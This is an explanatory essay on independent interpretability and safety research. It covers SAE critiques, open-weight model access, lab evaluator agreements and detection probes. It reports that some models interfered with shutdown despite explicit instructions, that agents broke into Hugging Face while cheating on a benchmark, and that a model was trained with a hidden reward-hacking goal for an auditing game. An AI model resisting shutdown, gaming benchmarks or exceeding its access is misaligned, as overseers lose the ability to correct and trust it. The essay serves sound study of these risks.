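The project needed so many resources because the team wanted a complete set of SAEs, covering every layer of two models at several levels of sparsity, so that other researchers could trace circuits from one end of a model to the other. An outsider who needs one SAE for one layer can avoid the massive storage by computing activations, training on them and discarding them as she goes. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, running the text through the first half of Gemma 2 9B would take about 50 hours and training the SAE another 31. At $3 an hour, that is roughly $245, though she would pay most of it again for each failed attempt.

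A probe needs very little storage by comparison. If a researcher saves one list of activations for each of 1,000 prompts, the lists take up 14 MB in total, about as much as a few photographs.

### Tools that outsiders can use for free

Once a lab has released a set of SAEs, other researchers don't have to train their own. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to Gemma 3, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each SAE also comes in a version for the chat model, which matters for safety because refusals and jailbreaks mostly concern chat models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) builds on this release to study what happens inside a model when developers train it further on example answers.

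The release also includes tools that cover several layers at once, because a model may spread one feature across layers, and an SAE trained on a single layer then shows only part of it. These tools take a lot of compute to train. If every layer connects to every later one, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, the type that spans a whole model, only for the two smallest Gemmas. For the others, they provided a tool that covers four selected layers. Outsiders who rely on ready-made tools can therefore trace complete circuits only in the two smallest models.

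A new researcher can start without renting compute. Google DeepMind offers free notebooks that teach how to use interpretability tools and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The website Neuronpedia lets visitors look up features in Gemma-3-12B, and it also offers steering and circuit tracing. Anthropic released code for its circuit-tracing method in 2025, so outsiders can apply the method to open-weight models.

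A researcher whose hardware can't run a large model can try the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service based at Northeastern University that keeps large open-weight models loaded on its own GPUs. She sends the service a short program that reads or overwrites chosen activations. The service runs the program inside the model and returns the results, so she doesn't have to download the parameters. She depends on the service to host the model she wants, and on whoever pays for its GPUs.

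Free tools also encourage people to study the models they were built for. Google has since released Gemma 4, so Gemma Scope 2 covers an older family. Google DeepMind also says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, which makes another release on this scale less certain. A newcomer who builds her whole project around ready-made SAEs may end up studying an outdated model because the software is convenient.

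### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

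Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the two figures fit together. It scored about 152 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 five months earlier, and three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159. The scores are uncertain by several points, so an estimated lag of four months could easily be three or six.

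The lag also depends on the skill. Estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, points out that Epoch's index relies on simple, standard test set-ups. Developers train models to work with more elaborate software, so the index may not reflect their performance in real use.

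Even seven months would be a short delay for most safety research. If a closed model gains an ability that creates a new risk, an outsider can probably study a comparable open-weight model within a year.

The open-weight models closest to the frontier are very large. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights need 2.8 TB of memory, or 20 GPUs with 141 GB each. Since providers usually rent these GPUs in groups of eight, a researcher would need three servers, which would cost about $96 an hour in total.

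Models that fit on one GPU are further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models are. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which runs on a 35-billion-parameter model, scored about 145 on Epoch's index in February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released within a week of it, scored about 157. This 12-point gap is 1.5 times the average gap for the best open-weight models. So although anyone may download the larger models, an outside researcher's budget still affects how up to date her findings are.

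### A study that anyone could have done

Google DeepMind's investigation of Palisade Research's shutdown test needed no SAEs, no activations and very little computing power. In the test, the model types a command to fetch each maths problem and has to submit all its answers at the end. It therefore can't finish the task if it types the command that triggers the shutdown.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan's team built a version of the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each set of instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight on to the next command, so even an attempt to submit its answers early counted as a failure.

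- With no instruction about shutdown, the model complied in 7% of runs.
- When the instructions asked it to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. In most of the remaining runs, its written reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.
- When the instructions stated that allowing the shutdown mattered more than anything else, it complied every time.
- It still complied every time when the team added that a newer model would replace it and that its own files would be wiped.

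The team also moved the shutdown to the end of the task, when obeying would not interrupt the model's work, and the model again complied in every run. These runs support Rajamanoharan's explanation that the model was trying to finish its work, because a model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more when threatened with replacement.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone, not just his team, could have run the experiment on an open reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1 and read its chain of thought. An open model is better for this purpose than many closed ones, whose developers hide the full reasoning from users, as OpenAI does with o3.

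A beginner later showed that he was largely right. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated the study while working full-time. The participant used Palisade's public code to test o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, 100 times with each set of instructions. The model resisted in about 15% of runs with Palisade's instructions and in none with Google DeepMind's clearer ones. Palisade had reported 23% for the same model and instructions, but the small sample could partly explain the difference.

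A hundred runs are enough to confirm a large effect but can miss a small one. If a model resists 2% of the time, the chance of seeing no resistance in 100 runs is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 1,000 runs, that chance is practically zero.

Small rates matter here because clearer instructions didn't stop every model from resisting shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Palisade researchers Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review of this evidence, notes that Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 67% of runs after one clarification, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". The review also argues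 that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Part of the disagreement comes from wording, since Google DeepMind's team found Palisade's clarified instructions less effective than its own.

Researchers also disagree about what the result means. A member of Palisade's team agrees that the models were mainly trying to finish the task and says Palisade never claimed they wanted to survive. Some critics of Google DeepMind's analysis find this worrying enough, because staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a more capable model might resist shutdown in situations nobody had thought to cover in its instructions. Nanda finds the result more reassuring, because if people can override a model's reasoning by stating their priorities, they have a practical way to control it. A newcomer with one or two rented GPUs could make progress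 on this by training an open-weight model to have a goal of its own, instead of giving it one in the prompt, and checking whether clear instructions still override it.

### What outsiders still can't study

Outsiders can prompt a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, but they can't read its activations, patch them or steer it. If the model behaves well in a test, they can't look inside it to check whether it recognised the test, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

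Researchers outside the labs also can't see the strongest models until a company decides to release them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had trained three unreleased models between July and October 2026 and was using its internal models to speed up its research. If one of these models misbehaved inside the company, outsiders would learn of it only if the company told them or let someone investigate.

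Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, are mostly private too. Researchers need them to find out when a behaviour first appeared and what training was under way then. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

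An outsider can find substitutes for some of this material. EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo are open-weight models whose developers also released training data and many checkpoints. An outsider can also train an open-weight model to misbehave and save her own checkpoints. With these she can study how bad behaviour develops in general, but she can't reconstruct a particular incident at OpenAI. For that, investigators need the agents' transcripts, details of how the company trained them and interviews with its staff.

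### When do findings on open models carry over?

Much of the value of outside research depends on whether results from open-weight models also hold for closed ones. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he expects models to keep representing many concepts as directions, even as they grow and their design changes. But he wouldn't be surprised if a reasoning model represented deception quite differently from an ordinary chatbot. He wants researchers to retest old findings on each new generation.

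Methods can carry over between models even when the details don't. Nanda's team found that probes could detect harmful requests, and Hoagy Cunningham at Anthropic later showed that probes also work on frontier models, including for requests about biological weapons and cybercrime. Anthropic had to train probes on its own model's activations, because a direction that represents "harmful" in one model represents nothing in particular in another. But the knowledge that a method requiring little compute was worth trying did carry over.

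Showing that a method fails is often more informative than showing that it works. One open-weight model on which a lie detector fails is enough to refute the claim that it works on any language model. But a detector that works on ten open-weight models may still fail on a closed one that is more capable or has learned to lie in a different way. This favours outsiders who look for faults in popular methods, as some of their best-known work has done.

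Findings about a particular behaviour are the hardest to generalise from one model to another. Clear instructions stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown but didn't entirely stop Grok 4, although both were leading models from the same year. The difference may come from how each company trained its model, which capability scores don't measure. An open-weight model with the same score as a closed one may therefore still be a poor substitute for it.

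Before she publishes, a researcher can gather a good deal of evidence about whether a finding will hold in frontier models. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the same kinds of SAEs and transcoders exist for all five sizes. An effect that grows stronger with each size is more likely to appear in a frontier model than one she has seen only in the 1-billion-parameter version. She can then repeat the main experiment on an open-weight model from another company to check that the effect isn't peculiar to Google's training. If the result holds there too, she can write down exactly what she expects to see in a closed model, so that someone with access can test it.

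### What the labs have promised outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have employee-like access and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This would let outsiders see checkpoints and incidents, which they have mostly been unable to do.

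It is less clear that they would get white-box access. An employee can attend meetings and read internal reports without being allowed to record a model's activations, so "employee-like" access may or may not include that. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* says that Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could access when it named its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty.

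Anthropic has since gone further. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. If it means this literally, evaluators will need to run their own experiments on activations, as Anthropic's staff do. But the announcement mainly describes deep access to information, which METR could have without access to a model's internals. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

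OpenAI was further behind. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

White-box access would be less useful to other researchers if evaluators couldn't publish what they found. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information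 but not to approve whole reports.

Even cooperative companies withhold a lot. For a separate METR study of how fast Anthropic's research was advancing, the company shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had redacted much of the report and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details could help competitors speed up too. Companies would probably object to a report on a model's internals for the same reason, because explaining how a model works may also help others build a better one.

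For now, only a few organisations have this access, and most newcomers won't work for them. Newcomers can still influence how evaluators use it. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. An outsider can develop such a test on open-weight models, measure how often it gives false alarms and publish the code for evaluators to run on a closed model.

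## What independent researchers have checked and corrected

The best checks by outside researchers have been of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Four teams published critical tests of SAEs in January and February 2025, using open-weight models and mostly modest budgets. Outside researchers have so far checked the labs' 2026 methods less often and less thoroughly.

### Why interpretability claims need checking

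Anyone can test a company's claim that its model translates well by giving the model a text. Interpretability researchers' claims about how a model reaches its answers are harder to check, because several explanations may fit the same experiments.

Work on tiny networks shows how easily this happens. Researchers gave a network two shuffles of five cards and trained it to name which of the 120 possible shuffles has the same effect as doing one after the other. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded that networks trained on tasks like this turn each operation, such as a shuffle, into a matrix and in effect multiply the matrices. Later that year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied similar networks and described a different algorithm, in which neurons sort the shuffles into families, such as all those that move the first card to third place. In 2024, a team that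 included Louis Jaburi and Jason Gross found structure that both groups had missed and partly united the two accounts.

Jaburi and Gross's team also tested their explanation more strictly, by turning it into a mathematical proof that a network must reach at least a certain accuracy. For 45% of the networks they trained on five-card shuffles, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of 95% or more, while the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. Specialists needed three attempts to explain these networks, which had only one hidden layer, so the first explanation of something inside a frontier model deserves little trust until somebody else has tried to refute it.

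A method can also work when the explanation behind it is wrong. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published ROME, a way to edit a fact that a language model has learned. To find where a model stores the location of the Space Needle, they added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which one brought the answer back. It was usually in the middle layers, so they changed parameters there, and the edits worked. For example, they made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

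A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues, from Google and the University of North Carolina, tested whether the search showed where to edit, and found that it hardly helped. They could often change a fact just as well by editing a layer where the search had found little. Roi Cohen, Mor Geva and colleagues then showed that edited models often fail to update other facts that follow from the new one. ROME remained a working technique, but its success was no longer good evidence about where models store facts. It was also unexpected that a team based largely at a company corrected a mainly academic one.

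Laypeople can't easily notice such mistakes. A journalist can try out a lab's new coding assistant, but if the lab says it looked inside the model and found no sign of deception, she can't tell whether its method would have found any. To check that, she needs someone who understands the method and doesn't work for the lab.

### Can SAEs find and control concepts?

The broadest of the early 2025 tests was *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) at Stanford. It compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published labels of Google DeepMind's SAEs, so each one had an SAE feature that supposedly matched it. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. At the reported price, the examples for 500 concepts cost less than $5.

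The researchers tested each method on detection and steering. Detection meant distinguishing texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't, including some that used a related word in another sense. The score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Steering meant making the model include the concept in its answers. Another language model then gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The researchers combined the grades with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

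| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small add-on to the model) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

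When the researchers used the examples instead of the labels to choose SAE features, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAEs often did contain a suitable feature, but it had the wrong label. They still barely beat a program that counted words. Choosing better features didn't improve steering, and telling the model what to write worked far better than any SAE. Prompting also beat every other steering method, so the result counts against steering in general as well as against SAEs. The closest method that worked on activations, a new one from the same team, scored 0.543.

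Sixteen months later, two researchers at the Technical University of Denmark published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026). They used labelled examples to choose and label the SAE features, and their SAEs then steered almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. This corrects the impression that SAE features are useless for steering. But LoRA was well behind prompting in the Stanford results. Using labelled examples also requires researchers to know in advance which concept they are looking for, and SAEs were supposed to help when they don't.

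### Do SAEs make better probes?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on probing, a task where they had a good chance of helping. An ordinary probe has to find a concept among thousands of activations. If an SAE has already separated the activations into concepts, a probe that uses the SAE's features should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad ones. The team collected 113 datasets, on subjects from grammar to whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and tested the probes with very few examples, with unbalanced datasets, with wrong labels and on texts unlike those in training.

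Kantamneni and Engels also avoided the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score, which makes SAEs look good by luck. They simulated a practitioner who chooses among five ordinary methods using one set of data and is scored on another. Then they added SAE probes to her options and checked whether her score improved. Her average score didn't improve in any of the conditions where they could run this comparison. With plenty of clean data, she chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall.

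One feature that did worse on unfamiliar texts seemed to detect mentions of a living room. It scored 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated those sentences into French. The feature had responded to the English phrase, so its label was too general.

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes did better on only 2.2% of their own datasets. They had no access to Anthropic's dataset, so they couldn't tell whether it was one of the rare favourable cases. Anthropic had also pooled information from every token in a text. When Kantamneni's team did the same for SAE probes, they beat ordinary probes that read only the last token 19.6% of the time. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes were also given a good way of using all the tokens,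 which shows that much of the apparent benefit had come from a weak baseline.

This was only partly an outside test. The two lead researchers were at MIT and did the work in the MATS training programme, but Nanda was the senior author and his Google DeepMind colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan advised them. Nanda also gave the Stanford team suggestions on how to choose SAE features.

### Would an SAE find meaning in noise?

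Many researchers had judged SAEs by how well a language model could explain their features. In this method, a model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. If the predictions are good, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bristol checked this score in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the kind of test that had exposed flaws in saliency maps years before. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the parameters with random numbers and trained SAEs on the result. Such a model has learned nothing, so an SAE can't find learned concepts in it. Yet in many settings, especially in the larger models, the SAE features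 scored about as well as those from the trained model. The scores fell almost to chance only in a separate comparison, in which the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of each word.

This is probably because text has structure of its own, and even a random network preserves some of it. A feature that is active only on the word "lion" is easy to describe, whether or not the model has learned anything about lions. Heap and colleagues found that features from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, while those from random models didn't. They therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something real, not that SAEs find nothing real.

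A year later, a Russian team studied the same question in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). They first made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they could check which ones each SAE recovered. In the more realistic of two versions, all four kinds of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The bias toward common features would worry an auditor, since the features she is looking for may be rare.

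The team then trained SAEs on real models but held parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of precise edits to the model, they scored 0.73, against 0.72. The comparison is slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than these scores suggest, because one version let the SAE's directions move as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with something the SAE has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That version could therefore still learn a good deal, although the standard tests should have shown a clearer difference.

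### Do two SAEs agree?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI tested whether SAEs could list all the features a model really uses. If such a list exists and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same model and data should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting values. They paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared only if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too.

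In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, the overlap was 42%, and across nine runs, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. Many of these features made sense to a reader, so any single SAE probably misses features that people would want to know about. Separate runs of an older type of SAE shared more features. The overlap therefore depends on the SAE's design, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has one true list of features.

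Paulo and Belrose also found a hidden flaw in evidence from Nikita Balagansky and colleagues, who had matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using Google DeepMind's SAEs. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started all those SAEs from the same seed, which had probably made the features easier to match. Balagansky later helped to refine the EleutherAI result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which found that the features that reappear from seed to seed account for most of an SAE's success in reconstructing activations and predicting text. The others matter little individually, but together they often cover the same small region of activation space, which each SAE divides up differently. An auditor could reasonably rely on a feature that several SAEs find and treat the rest with caution.

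### Did the labs change course?

By December 2025, Google DeepMind had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It is hard to say how much outside research influenced this decision, because the lab's own experiments had led to similar conclusions and Nanda had worked on one of the outside tests. Anthropic continued to use SAEs.

The four tests probably did more to change how other researchers work. A researcher who presents a new kind of SAE is now expected to compare it with a probe, a random model and a second seed, or explain why she didn't. *AxBench* gave later researchers a common test, which Jørgensen and Hansen used to argue for the opposing view.

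### Anthropic's circuits and a change of synonym

Researchers usually trace a large model's circuits in a copy in which transcoders replace some of its parts. The trace describes the original model only if the copy computes the same thing.

In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff, two specialists in formal verification at the Technical University of Munich, tested how far one can trust such stand-ins. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines how SAE and transcoder features for five families of open-weight models change when words in the input are replaced with synonyms from a dictionary. In its leading example, a request about growing a pathogen most strongly activates features about pathogens. After a small change of wording, the most active features are about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

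The size of the effect varied a great deal. The researchers compared the 20 most active features before and after each change, using the Jaccard index:

*J* = features in both sets ÷ features in either set

When one word was replaced, *J* averaged 0.37 across the layers of GPT-2's SAE and 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B's. For two sets of 20 features with *s* in common, *J* = *s*/(40 − *s*), so the sets shared about 11 features in GPT-2 and 17 or 18 in Gemma. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, they shared about five in GPT-2 and 14 in Gemma.

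Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. A dictionary synonym can change the meaning of a sentence, and GPT-2's next-word prediction changed after 21% of the single-word replacements. If the model's computation changes, its features should change too. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how far each stand-in's output could differ from that of the part it imitates, and proved upper limits on the difference. For GPT-2, the difference was substantial and grew in later layers. By taking these limits into account when training an SAE, they reduced its limit by about 90%, but they could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features after a change of wording.

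The critique applies only indirectly to Anthropic's circuit tracing. Anthropic uses transcoders that span many layers, which the Munich researchers leave to future work, and it corrects the stand-in for each prompt it studies. But each correction applies to only one prompt, so a circuit that holds for a request may not hold for a paraphrase of it. An outsider could test this because the code is public.

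### The global-workspace paper

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a much bolder claim. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a small change in a model's activations would affect the words it later produces, averaged over many texts. It picks out concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. The researchers called the collection of these concepts the J-space and argued that it works like the "global workspace," a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use and that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious thought in people.

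In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French and named the franc as the country's old currency, but it kept writing in fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic, when researchers kept Claude from using its J-space, it still chatted normally but lost its more advanced reasoning. The J-space also has clear safety uses. When Claude read search results that the researchers had made up, its J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fraud" that Claude didn't necessarily write.

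Anthropic invited outsiders to comment before publication, and some of their comments led to changes in the paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory. They objected that information enters a human workspace all at once or not at all, and that the paper hadn't shown this for Claude. They also thought 25 simultaneous concepts was too many, since people can hold only three or four things in mind. Anthropic ran more experiments and found that the J-space switched quickly to one interpretation when the evidence was ambiguous, and that its 25 or so words expressed only about six coherent ideas. These experiments improved the paper, but Anthropic had chosen the reviewers,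 and Dehaene and Naccache had reason to welcome a paper that supports their theory.

In the same collection, Nanda reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model. He works for a competitor, so his replication is independent of Anthropic but doesn't come from outside the AI labs. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model, which at least shows that people without access to Claude can use the lens.

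The neuroscientist Erik Hoel was far more critical. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, he calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. Gurnee's team selected representations that a model can report, and Hoel thinks they then loosened the definition of a workspace until it required little beyond what comes with being reportable. He also notes that, according to the paper, the older logit lens reveals much of the same structure. His objection is strong against claims about consciousness but matters less for safety, where the lens only has to reveal what a model is working on. The definition of "reportable" also doesn't imply that Claude would keep writing Spanish after the swap.

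Two mathematical papers examine what the lens tends to pick out, which matters more to a safety researcher. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging over many texts favours directions that keep the same role from text to text, persist from token to token and grow from layer to layer. If one direction grows by 5% in each layer and another stays the same, the first counts for about seven times as much after 40 layers (1.05⁴⁰). The effect is not always strong, particularly near the output. But a lens that favours widely shared directions may make the J-space look more like a workspace than it is, and may miss a thought that matters in only one situation.

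*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the lens's signal comes from a few pairs of positions in a text. Some link a token to its near neighbours, and others involve tokens that carry a concept. The paper proposes building the lens without the remaining pairs, which it treats as noise. If that works on open-weight models, Anthropic could adopt it for Claude, as labs have done with other outside improvements to their tools.

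### What limits outside checking

Outsiders can test a lab's method thoroughly, but they can rarely settle a claim about one of its models. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Spanish experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an outsider fails to reproduce the result on an open-weight model, Anthropic can reply that the models differ, and it may be right. Kantamneni's team found that missing data causes the same problem.

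Researchers may also get less credit for a check than for an invention. The Stanford benchmark came with a new steering method, and the Munich critique with a new way to verify and train stand-ins. Perhaps the researchers just had good ideas, but a newcomer who plans only a replication should expect more difficulty getting others interested in it. The work is at least affordable. In the Russian study, each SAE took about 12 hours on one GPU. Training three kinds of SAE at five levels of sparsity, each in one normal and three partly random versions, takes 60 runs. At $3 per GPU-hour, that costs about $2,200 for one layer of one model.

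Outside checkers make mistakes too. The Stanford team underestimated what SAEs could do with better labels, and another outside team showed the error. This is a reason to have more than one group of checkers, preferably with different training. The Munich researchers brought methods from formal verification that few people in interpretability know, and Dehaene and Naccache proposed tests they had developed for human brains.

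### How many checkers are enough?

The eight studies of SAEs and transcoders described here, from the Stanford benchmark to the Munich critique, have 34 authors in total, two of whom work at Google DeepMind. If each author spent four months on average, which is a guess, the studies took about 11 person-years. They appeared over 20 months, so this is equivalent to about seven people working full time. If four other methods (probes, circuit tracing, the J-lens and natural language autoencoders) each deserve as much attention, the field would need about 35 full-time checkers, out of the 120 to a few hundred people who now work in it.

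This crude estimate supports having a few dozen checkers in several independent groups, but not hundreds. Timing matters as much as the number of checkers. In early 2025, four teams were testing SAEs at once and a lab was reaching similar conclusions on its own, so a fifth team would have added little. The J-lens had received much less scrutiny by October 2026, even though it could soon help decide whether a model is safe to release.

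The most valuable checker is therefore someone who tests a method before labs depend on it, knows how to build a strong, simple alternative, and has no stake in the outcome. A newcomer can be that person. For example, she could write down what result would count against the newer J-lens, then repeat the language swap on several open-weight models with both the J-lens and the logit lens.

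## What interpretability has done for safety so far

Since 2025, frontier labs have begun to examine their models' internals as a routine part of testing, and probes have become practical for monitoring models. But the clearest successes come from contests and experiments. There is little public evidence that a lab has changed or delayed a model because of something it found in the model's internals.

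### A contest to find a hidden goal

In March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the results of an auditing game, in which investigators look for a problem deliberately planted in a model. The organisers gave a language model the secret goal of exploiting mistakes in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, to get high scores.

They planted the goal in two steps. First they trained the model on made-up documents about odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Then they trained it to exploit some of these preferences. The model also began to exploit preferences that the second step had left out, which suggests that it had learned a general goal as well as the specific behaviors it was trained on.

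Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three that could examine its internals and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that one team with SAEs won so quickly that its member in New York had finished before colleagues on the West Coast started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team and did less well.

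It is harder to tell how much the SAEs contributed. The losing team lacked both the internals and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered. Four teams are also too few to separate the value of a tool from its users' skill or luck. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, had proved a good alternative to SAEs in this contest. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and that fewer tasks need interpretability than he had thought.

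Semantic search requires the training data, though, which labs have but outsiders studying an open-weight model usually don't. Those outsiders can still examine the model's internals, so SAEs may be more useful to them than the contest suggests.

Amodei said that the exercise gave Anthropic practical experience using interpretability to find flaws, but that the company still needed to scale up the methods. The exercise also gave researchers a problem with a known answer, which they rarely have, so they could tell whether an investigation had succeeded.

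### Why Google DeepMind lost faith in SAEs

In the same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had failed a test. The team wanted a detector that could recognise a harmful request even when the user disguised it with a new jailbreak.

They trained their detectors on about 4,000 requests, some with one of four jailbreaks added, and tested them on 3,850 others that included two jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. They also included some harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one that only asked the model to put an alarming text into capital letters. A detector that only reacted to alarming words would wrongly flag these.

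The team expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few features, such as ones for danger or violence, should pick up fewer accidental patterns from its training examples. The results went the other way:

- An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training requests and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.
- The best single SAE feature couldn't even separate the training requests properly.
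- A probe using about 20 SAE features could separate them, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers then trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations. The probe's score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar requests, but by almost 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had apparently lost information that mattered most for unfamiliar requests.

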